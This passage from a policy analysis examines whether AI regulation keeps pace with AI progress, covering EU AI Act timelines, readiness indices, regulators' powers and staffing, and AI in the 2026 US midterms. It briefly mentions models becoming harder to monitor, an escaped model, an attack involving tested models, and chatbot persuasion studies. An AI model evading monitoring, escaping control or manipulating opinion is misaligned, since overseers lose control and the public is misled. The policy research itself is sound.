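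None of these scales suits every purpose. A regulator who fears a specific ability, such as running a cyberattack without human help, needs to know when models will acquire it, which can't be determined from a ratio. But anyone who says the gap is "widening" should specify the scale, because exponential growth in capability guarantees a growing difference in hours even if governments do as well as before.

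### The timeline of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force about 39 months later, in August 2024. Over a delay of that length, the time horizon would grow roughly 48-fold if it doubled every seven months and 860-fold if it doubled every four. The first figure is closer to what happened, since the time horizon doubled about every seven months for most of that period. The second is the growth that the same delay would allow at the more recent pace. Small errors in *D* change these results greatly because *D* is in the exponent.

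Entry into force is only one possible end point, because different parts of the Act apply at different times.

| Part of the AI Act | Date of the text | Date of application | Lag in months | Gap if *D* = 7 | Gap if *D* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 | 48 | 860 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | December 2023 | August 2025 | 20 | 7 | 32 |
| High-risk uses, original date | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | 510 | 55,000 |
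| High-risk uses, postponed date | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | 2,500 | 880,000 |

The duties for general-purpose models have a much shorter lag because they were not in the 2021 proposal. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the Act was still under negotiation, and legislators added a chapter on these models before reaching a political agreement in December 2023. Legislators can respond to new information late in a slow process, so measuring the lag from the first draft exaggerates how dated parts of the final law are.

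The high-risk duties, by contrast, were delayed. Under the amended dates that Liu lists, they apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that European safety law already covers. For the listed uses, the delay adds 16 months to *L*, which multiplies the gap by about five at a seven-month doubling time and by 16 at a four-month one.

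The 880,000 figure should not be taken literally, because the trend may not last for 79 months. Most of the high-risk duties also don't depend on how capable a system is. For example, an employer who has to keep records of how software ranks job applicants, and have a person oversee it, can do both however capable the software is. The postponement happened partly because the technical standards for compliance weren't ready, and experts who finish those standards in 2027 can use what they know by then. The formula gives the age of a rule's assumptions, so it matters most for rules based on an assumption about capability, such as the training-compute threshold.

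The table also counts time only up to the day a rule applies, but the rule keeps getting more out of date after that. By early December 2026, the Act had been in force for another 28 months, or four more doublings at the slower pace. An amendment can restart the count for the part it changes, but a law that nobody revisits falls steadily further behind.

### Counting AI laws

Counts of AI laws are the most widely quoted measure of how governments are responding. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found no AI laws in the G20 countries in 2016 and 11 new ones in 2025. The United States passed the most over the decade, with 25, followed by South Korea with 17.

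The growth looks less impressive as a yearly rate. The country totals add up to 96 laws. Of these, 11 passed in 2025 and about 85 from 2017 to 2024, or nearly 11 a year, so 2025 was an average year. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) presents the same data as a running total, which would keep rising even if legislatures passed fewer laws each year.

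The number of AI laws passed each year by American states rose from fewer than 10 in 2020 to 150 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. An earlier edition gives 49 for 2023 and 131 for 2024. If both editions used the same counting method, the number of new laws grew by 167 per cent in 2024 but by only 15 per cent in 2025. However, CCIA counted 131 laws for 2025, which is 19 fewer than Stanford HAI did. That difference is as large as the increase from 2024 to 2025 in Stanford HAI's figures.

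The counts differ partly because they define an AI law differently. The state tracker includes only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it could miss a law about "automated decision systems". The international count uses a wider set of search terms, followed by AI-based analysis and manual checks, but it counts a huge law with a dozen AI provisions as one law. Stanford HAI warns that the number of laws doesn't measure their significance.

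Some of these laws don't increase the capacity to govern AI. Montana's Right to Compute Act, for example, limits the government's power to restrict computing, and Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. Counts of federal regulations have the same problem. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) recorded 25 AI-related regulations in 2023 and 59 in 2024, and the next edition recorded 58 in 2025. The total barely changed from 2024 to 2025, but federal policy reversed direction. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58, including the order that replaced President Biden's framework for safe AI with a policy of removing barriers to the industry.

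Stanford HAI also counts the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI, a rough measure of how much Congress wants to learn about it. The number rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023 and was 102 in 2025. Industry's share of the witnesses rose from 13 per cent in the Congress of 2017 and 2018 to 37 per cent in 2025, while the share from universities fell from 26 to 15 per cent. This shift may add to the risk of regulatory capture.

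Comparing these counts with the doubling time cannot show whether law is keeping up with AI. A legislature that passed twice as many AI laws every four months would not govern AI twice as well, and companies would soon be unable to follow them all. The counts do show that governments' formal authority over AI has grown since 2016 and that this growth had slowed by 2025.

### Readiness indices

Readiness indices are meant to measure more than legislation, and they combine dozens of indicators into one score for each country. The best known is the Government AI Readiness Index, which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) produce for the consultancy Oxford Insights. Its 2025 edition covers 195 governments and uses 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience.

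Governance is only one part of the index's score. The index measures how well a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", and a country can do well by having many data centres, a strong AI industry and good online services. The United States comes first, although it has no federal law on the safety of frontier models. Because the index is designed to measure readiness to use AI, it is a poor guide to whether a government could restrain a developer.

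The index also works poorly as a series over time. Earlier editions asked how ready a government was to use AI in public services, and the 2025 edition changed both the question and the indicators. China rose from 23rd place to 8th. Some of that rise may be real, and Iida and colleagues think China still deserves a higher place than they could give it from the outside. The 2025 ranking was also revised after its release. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*, used the December 2025 version, which put China 6th, but the revised version that replaced it in January put China 8th.

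Other indices measure governance more directly but have similar problems. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) evaluates national AI governance in 40 countries, up from 14 in its first edition, so a change in the average would mostly reflect the added countries. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) scores government frameworks and initiatives, the work of civil society groups, and conditions that help both, and it deducts points for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. Its methodology paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), states that the index does not directly assess whether the measures it counts are effective.

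If these indices measured the same quality, they would rank countries similarly. In *Are we ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2025) converted the scores to a common scale and calculated the correlation between each pair of indices. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The average correlation was 0.47 across five indices, and it fell to 0.33 when he added AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI, the two most concerned with governance.

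The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one index that the other accounts for, which is about 22 per cent at 0.47 and about 11 per cent at 0.33. Individual correlations vary widely around these averages, from 0.93 between the Oxford index and the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index to −0.44 between the Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford's measure of AI "vibrancy". India's best and worst rankings are 61 places apart, while those of the United States are four apart.

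Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because the seven indices cover different countries and years, and an index of start-ups and research measures something different from an index of human rights protections. But Levy Yeyati found that even their scores for innovation and research, which are supposed to measure the same thing, had an average correlation of only 0.58. He also warns that governments "invest for the index", for instance by publishing an impressive strategy instead of training the officials who would carry it out. A rising score could therefore reflect efforts to raise the score rather than a greater capacity to govern AI.

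Combining indices doesn't solve the problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes both the Oxford and the IMF index in its score for democracy and AI governance. The two are closely correlated, so the score counts much of the same information twice. The other indices could use the study's scale for legislation, which gives 6 points to a law on the books, 8 to one in partial enforcement and 10 to one in full enforcement. But the scale is coarse, since a law that applies in part would get 8 points whether its remaining duties were due next month or, after a postponement, in two years.

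### Scoring the texts of AI rules

Another approach is to check which risks the text of the rules covers. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 prominent instruments, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, against 29 types of risk. A score of 0 meant the text did not mention the risk, 1 meant it only mentioned the risk, 2 meant it contained specific provisions, and 3 meant that audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body backed those provisions.

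The average over all 609 combinations was 0.64 out of 3. Franklin also grouped the 29 risks into eight categories, which gives 168 combinations. Of these, 58 per cent scored 0, 30 per cent scored 1, 10 per cent scored 2 and 2 per cent scored 3. That 2 per cent is three or four combinations, almost all from the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

Company policies scored higher than the AI Act on some of the risks that frontier developers worry about most. On alignment and control, Anthropic's policy averaged 2.3 and the Act averaged 1.3. The Act ranks higher on enforcement, since no voluntary framework received a 3 on any risk. A company can also rewrite its policy at any time, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its pledge to pause. Economic risks had the lowest average, 0.30, and Franklin notes that no company is likely to write binding rules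 about its own market power.

The review is useful for showing what these documents leave out, but the average of 0.64 is a poor measure of how well they protect people. Suppose each of the 29 risks were covered by one strong, fully enforced law and ignored by the other 20 instruments. The average would be only 0.14, even though every risk would be covered somewhere. Specialised laws pull the average down, and so do declarations that governments never meant to be enforceable. A better summary would describe, for each country, what the strongest rule that applies there does about each risk.

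The review has other limits. Franklin chose the instruments and assigned the scores, so someone else might score them differently, although the published excerpts and reasoning let readers check. The list leaves out general laws on negligence, fraud and discrimination, which defenders of existing law would look to first. The review also describes a single moment in April 2026, so its scores can't establish a trend. Franklin argues that the lag is growing because the AI Act took about three years, while the step from GPT-4 to autonomous agents took about two, but two durations can't establish a trend either. If Franklin repeated the exercise every year with the same instruments and rules, the change in the scores would be more informative than their level.

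### Institutional response time

Better measures would record when something happened and when an institution dealt with it. Liu proposes measuring how long AI's effects take to become visible and how long institutions then take to respond. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) similarly lists "governance latency" among the things evaluators should examine, but neither source supplies measurements.

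A few measures of governance capacity can be calculated from public dates, such as how long regulators took to act after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data after four months. China's rules on generative AI took effect after eight and a half months, and the European Union's duties for general-purpose models after 32. If a measure of AI capability doubles every seven months, it reaches about 1.5, 2.3 and 24 times its starting level over these delays. The United States still had no comparable federal law after four years.

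Italy was quick because it used a privacy law that was already in force, which supports the view that regulators can respond faster with existing general laws than with new ones. But a short response time is a good sign only if the response fits the problem, and Italy's order covered personal data and age checks, not everything ChatGPT could do. OpenAI made changes and restored the service within about a month.

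The measured response time also depends on the starting point. California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026, less than seven months after the state published an expert report on the subject, but 23 months after a legislator introduced an earlier bill in February 2024, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The end point is also debatable. Liu counts opening a formal regulatory review as a response, but not a public statement or a preliminary consultation. By that standard, Newsom's executive order of September 2026 might count as a response two months after the attack on Hugging Face, even though it gave AI developers no new duties.

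Measuring response times only for problems that have already led to rules makes institutions look faster than they are. Suppose three of five problems led to rules after 10, 20 and 30 months, while the other two still have no rule after 50. The average for the finished cases is 20 months. Counting the unfinished cases as 50 months each raises the average to 32, and the true figure must be higher. The bias is worse for recent problems. One that appeared a year ago can only have a response time of under a year or none at all, so a chart of finished cases will seem to show institutions getting faster. Researchers can avoid this by including the unfinished cases and estimating the median, as medical researchers do when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

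The cases are too few to show a reliable trend in *L*. The EU has lengthened its delay for high-risk uses. China took about four months to bring its draft rules on generative AI into force, but nearly a year for its later rules on labelling AI-generated content. California could act within months if it passes an urgency measure in 2027. The evidence that *D* has fallen is stronger, though its exact value is uncertain. So the gap has probably widened in relative terms since 2024, mainly because AI progress sped up; lawmaking is not known to have slowed.

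### Reporting latency, coverage and enforcement

Reporting latency is the time between an event and when the responsible institution has reliable information about it. Legal deadlines may be getting shorter, as the report to Newsom recommends, but actual reporting times may not match them. To show whether latency is falling, a regulator would have to publish the typical delay each year and estimate how many incidents it heard about only from the press.

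ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* (2026) reports that the average score of major developers on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. The index added companies and changed some of its questions between editions, so the fall doesn't prove that the same companies became more secretive. The number of documented AI incidents rose from 233 to 362 in 2025. Wider use of AI and closer attention from journalists could each explain part of the rise.

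Measures of governance are also published with a delay. Our World in Data updated its count of AI laws in April 2026, with figures up to 2025, and expects the next update in April 2027. A law passed in January 2026 would therefore be missing from the count for about 15 months. At the faster doubling time, capability would grow 13-fold in that period.

Coverage is the share of AI systems, or of their uses, that falls under some enforceable requirement. Liu explains that speed is misleading without coverage, because a regulator might respond within days to every problem it can see and still miss most of them if only a few companies have to report. Franklin's scores are a crude measure of how many risks the rules cover, but there is no equivalent for AI systems because nobody has a complete list of them. Industrial robots are much easier to count than chatbots, but even the worldwide average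 Liu cites, 177 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, doesn't show which robots run on general AI models or which tasks they have taken over.

A rule can also cover people who have no practical way to use it. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) describes households in Jordan, which has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy. A domestic worker there may not know that a camera sends video of her to her employer's phone, or where to complain about it. National assessments miss this because they rely on what officials and experts report. Albayaydh and Flechais propose supplementing the national scores with short household surveys. Most of their detailed evidence comes from one country and concerns smart-home devices, and they don't know whether the problem is smaller in countries with stronger institutions.

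Enforcement actions per year would show whether authorities use their powers. Stanford HAI's policy chapter covers strategies, laws, hearings, regulations and public spending, but has no section on fines or orders. A count of enforcement actions would be hard to interpret alone. Few penalties could mean that companies obey the law or that the regulator has too few staff to catch violations, and one large case may matter more than 50 small ones. Comparing penalties with complaints, inspections and reported incidents would help show which explanation is right. The AI Act's high-risk duties can't be enforced until December 2027, so a count for them can't begin before then.

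## The legal powers and expertise of the bodies that oversee AI developers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are already enforceable, unlike its duties for high-risk systems. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which opened in 2024, gained the power to investigate and fine the developers of those models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has a large technical staff but no legal power over developers. The United States government has shown that it can keep a model from customers, but it has no law written for that purpose and only a small office to test models.

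### What the AI Office can demand

The Office usually starts by asking a developer for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 of the Act lets the Office require documents and any other information needed to show compliance. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the European Union.

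The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation. The limit is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The 7 per cent limit often cited in the press applies to banned uses of AI. The Commission is willing to impose fines on that scale. In July it fined Google €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act.

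The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August, which is probably when the Commission made them public. They were titled "Simple request for information". In European competition cases a company may decline to answer a simple request, but Article 91 obliges model developers to reply. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others copyright and the summaries of training data that many of the companies had not published.

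The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A month later, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

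By late November, enforcement had not visibly gone beyond these questions. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, said in an interview that she expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). But a regulator that fines a company without a solid case may lose in court, and it needs answers to its questions to build that case.

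Political pressure may also hold the Commission back. After the Google fine, President Trump accused the European Union of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most leading AI developers are American, so a large fine on one of them could start a trade dispute in which the AI Office would have little say.

### The exemption for testing before release

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. This exemption may cover the attack on Hugging Face that prompted many of these questions. The legislators wanted to protect research, and requiring a laboratory to go through the full compliance process for every experiment would be impractical.

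The exemption has limits. Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, or once people in Europe use its output. On this reading, the Act could cover an unreleased model that writes code for the developer's staff, even though it does not cover a model under test. This distinction is hard to apply at a company whose unreleased models help build their successors, because the same model may do useful work and undergo tests in the same week.

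A developer might also find it harder to rely on the exemption when testing a model it already sells. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. The developer of a model on the European market has to manage the model's systemic risks, and that duty does not obviously stop when the company runs another test. OpenAI could reply that the tested version, which refused fewer requests, was not the product it sold.

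The exemption hasn't stopped the Commission from asking about such incidents. The exemption would matter more if the Commission ordered a developer to change how it runs tests, because the developer could then ask a court to rule that the order was outside the Act's scope.

### Hiring in Brussels

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would open that June with more than 140 staff (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). The office reached that number about two years later. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission had budgeted no additional financing for the office through 2027. By early 2025 European Business Review had called the office "massively understaffed", and in May Euronews (2025) reported a new plan to reach 140 staff by the end of the year.

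Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes the obstacles to recruitment in the autumn of 2025. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn over $1 million. Employees had to be EU citizens, and the office faced pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring took several months, during which some candidates accepted other jobs. The office still recruited some strong researchers, but at least two of its staff left that year for the British institute.

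Senior posts also took a long time to fill. Applications for a lead scientific adviser, who helps to evaluate models, closed in December 2024, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, only in the summer of 2026. The safety unit, which supervises the most capable models, had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the new head, Matthieu Delescluse, is an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety.

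Sources differ on the unit's size. Virkkunen told Parliament in mid-2026 that it had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan gives 36 and tportal 37. A researcher cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* says about 35 people supervise the most powerful models and thinks the work needs more than 150.

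The Act provides for a scientific panel of outside experts that advises the Office and can alert it to a dangerous model. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, said of AI oversight in a September interview with the New York Times that people assume there are adults in the room, but "there are no adults in this room" (The Indian Express carried the article).

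The Office also depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, for example about how much computing power they used. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself. Until those are ready, the Commission will not be able to make full use of its right to inspect models.

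### American agencies and the Supreme Court

An American equivalent of the AI Office would face two legal problems that the Supreme Court has created since 2024. The first concerns who decides what a law means. For 40 years, courts accepted a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, a doctrine called Chevron deference after the 1984 case that established it.

LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) illustrates Chevron deference with a law that let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". Manufacturers argued that motors of one to three horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A judge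 in the same case would now have to decide what "small" most likely means, giving weight to the department's opinion only as far as it was persuasive.

The change matters for AI because agencies often have to regulate it under old statutes. The Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair or deceptive practices dates from 1938, and a company can now argue more easily that a new AI rule goes beyond what those words allow. However, *Loper Bright* concerns how courts interpret laws, and judges still give weight to an agency's findings of fact, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Congress can also give an agency discretion explicitly. If a statute let the Commerce Department define "frontier model", a court would ask only whether the department had stayed within that discretion.

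The second problem is presidential control. A 1935 precedent let Congress bar presidents from firing the heads of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission over policy. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, and the Supreme Court heard her case that December. According to Kornbluh, the Court has since allowed presidents to fire the heads of most independent agencies at will.

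This leaves Congress with an awkward choice. If it gives an agency broad discretion, the agency can update its rules as AI changes, but the president can fire an official who uses that discretion in unwelcome ways. If it writes specific duties into the statute, the president has to follow them too, but they will go out of date, as a fixed compute threshold does.

### Export controls and "presidential regulation"

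The Commerce Department avoided these problems in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. It cited national security, and Dagens PS attributes the decision to concern that the models could carry out cyberattacks. Legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of intervention "presidential regulation" and, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's summary, argue that it is less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary rulemaking.

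Export control law explains much of the difference. Congress exempted most export control decisions from notice and comment and from the usual court review because they often involve weapons and secret intelligence. With an ordinary AI rule, the government would publish its reasons, which Anthropic could challenge and other companies could study. When the government lifted the restriction after a few weeks of private talks, other developers had little way of knowing what had satisfied officials or what might lead them to act again.

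The department did act quickly, about two months after Anthropic's warning about Mythos, while Trahan and Obernolte's bill was still waiting for a vote. A defender of the intervention could argue that, if the danger was real, an opaque decision in two months was better than waiting three years for a transparent one. But the public can't tell whether the danger was real, because the government didn't have to show its evidence. The government could also use the same power to punish a company that had fallen out with the president.

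### The federal testing centre

The Commerce Department also houses the government's main office for testing AI models. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its mandate is to develop tests and standards and to evaluate models with their developers' agreement. Kornbluh describes its latest testing programme as secret and voluntary. The centre has no power to demand a model or to stop the release of one that does badly.

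Kornbluh puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, which is close to what Congress set aside for the original institute in 2024. The budget has apparently barely changed while the models have improved greatly. If a specialist cost $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. The centre would then be about as large as the AI Office's safety unit but would lack the AI Office's powers.

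A body with no special access can still find serious problems, as the Government Accountability Office did when it got attack plans from four chatbots. Investigators who pose as ordinary users don't need a company's cooperation, and the company has no chance to prepare. But they can't examine unreleased models or find out why the safeguards failed. The office also can't order a fix. It reports to Congress and makes recommendations, which an AI company is free to ignore.

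### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute had an easier start than either of its counterparts. It opened in 2023 with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures in Transformer. Budgets for the AI Act are hard to compare, because Chatham House's figure of €1 billion for enforcing and implementing it presumably includes much more than the office itself.

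By August 2025 the institute had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, compares it to a start-up within government. A regulator needs staff to handle complaints, draft guidance and defend decisions in court. The institute has fewer legal duties, so it can concentrate on studying models.

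The institute depends on developers to grant it access to those models voluntarily. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release with the companies' agreement. The institute can't compel a developer to hand over a model, answer questions or delay a launch. Britain's government promised AI legislation but, Chatham House notes, has since concentrated on attracting American investment.

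Voluntary access has some advantages. Engineers may speak more freely to researchers who can't fine their employer, and a company can share a model early without a detailed legal review. The institute might learn less from friendly companies if Britain gave it legal powers. But a company can withdraw its cooperation when a test is likely to embarrass it, which is when the public most needs the results. The AI Office no longer has this problem, at least legally, because according to what Virkkunen told Parliament, information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August.

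### What three states require

State laws give American officials some information that no federal law requires developers to disclose. California's law imposes its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above its compute threshold. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

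New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will start designating and overseeing independent organisations that verify AI risks. Neither California nor New York requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

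Carrying out these laws also takes expertise that a state may not have. California's emergency office is used to wildfires and earthquakes, and it would probably need outside help to judge whether a developer's account of an escaped model was complete. The auditors could supply some of that help if the state can tell good auditors from bad ones.

### Promises and international bodies

The White House accord of September 2026 adds no legal authority. NDTV Profit reports that Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, committing the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, so the accord might have some indirect legal force. But Trump, who sponsored the accord, can now fire the commissioners who would bring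 such a case.

The United Nations has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. Neither can inspect a company or issue a binding order. Chatham House argues that the UN generally can't override sovereign states on technology and that its search for consensus tends to weaken the resulting agreements. The panel could still be useful if it gave smaller countries an assessment of AI they couldn't afford to produce themselves.

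Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed up, according to Uuk. Without the United States or China, the body would lack authority over most frontier developers. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would reject "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

### Is expertise growing as fast as the task?

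The available staff figures cover only the AI Office and the UK institute, and they are approximate.

| Date | AI Office | Staff on the AI Act or its most capable models | UK institute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | about 85 | about 30 on the Act | over 150 | European Business Review |
| May 2025 | about 100 | | | Euronews |
| August to autumn 2025 | over 125 | | about 250 | Transformer |
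| Mid-2026 | over 140 | over 40 in the safety unit | | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | about 145 | about 35 on the most capable models | | Dagens PS |

The AI Office's staff grew by about 70 per cent in the 17 months to July 2026. At that pace it would double every 22 months, while METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can handle, doubles in about four. The office's workload depends less on task length than on how many developers it supervises, how many incidents they have and how long it takes to evaluate a model, so its staff doesn't need to double whenever the time horizon does.

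The job looks manageable by the first of these measures, because few companies train the most capable models. If an assessment like METR's at Anthropic took eight people 11 weeks, a unit of 40 that spent half its time on such assessments could finish about a dozen a year. Touzet recommends concentrating on the few companies that train these models. But Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that the Office shouldn't spend all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, since the Act covers other risks too.

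The number of documented AI incidents, a rough guide to the rest of the workload, rose by 55 per cent in 2025. The AI Office's staff grew almost as much, by nearly half between the start of that year and the autumn, although most of the incidents wouldn't have been the Office's responsibility.

The amount of work needed for testing has grown much faster. If three people attempt each of 100 two-hour tasks so that METR can time them, they spend 600 hours. With 40-hour tasks they spend 12,000 hours, or more than six years of one person's working time. Regulators can use tests that take less work, but these may miss what a model can do when it works alone for days. Government expertise in testing is almost certainly growing too slowly, particularly in the United States, where the testing budget has stayed about the same.

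The Commission is trying to reduce the AI Office's staff shortage. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* mentions 40 new contract posts in two of the office's units. These may be largely the same jobs. If all 40 people joined the safety unit, it would have about 80. Voss said in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200.

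## Whether election authorities can govern AI persuasion and fabricated media

US elections have no equivalent of the EU's AI Office. Thousands of state and local offices run the voting, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting and phone calls. None of them supervises the companies whose AI tools campaigns use. The November 2026 midterms were the first US elections in which AI-generated ads appeared regularly on television and social media.

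### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, began counting AI ads in May. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put spending on them at $19.7 million or more. By 11 October the group had found 220 ads with more than $137 million behind them, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the figure at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) gives the 2024 total as under $50,000.

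The Wesleyan Media Project finds these ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and flagging images that look artificial, which it then tries to confirm are AI-made (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). This method misses any use of AI that nobody notices, so the true total is higher. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 per cent of the ads in the October count had no disclaimer. The real share is probably higher, because the method finds labelled ads more easily than unlabelled ones.

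The dollar figures are estimates of what sponsors spent on showing the ads, not on AI. Some ads used AI only to improve the pictures. Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026) describes one Oklahoma candidate's ad that carried an AI disclaimer without specifying what AI had done. The total is modest for an American election. Ads supporting Republican Senate candidates cost $267 million in the two weeks to 11 October alone, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). But AI makes ads much cheaper to produce. One ad maker said a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000.

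Republican candidates and groups accounted for over 90 per cent of the final spending. Some of the ads were obvious jokes, such as one showing Democrats in Greek armour hiding inside a Trojan horse, but others looked real. In Texas, the Republican Ken Paxton released a video of his Democratic opponent for the Senate, James Talarico, apparently making controversial statements. The video displayed an AI label for three seconds, according to UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*.

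### What the persuasion experiments measured

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments with chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, describes experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation of about nine minutes, and the researchers compared them with a control group. One of the most persuasive models, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale.

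Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The result for a small open model may matter most to regulators. Adding a second model to pick the small model's most persuasive replies raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. A rule that applied only above a training-compute threshold would not cover such a model.

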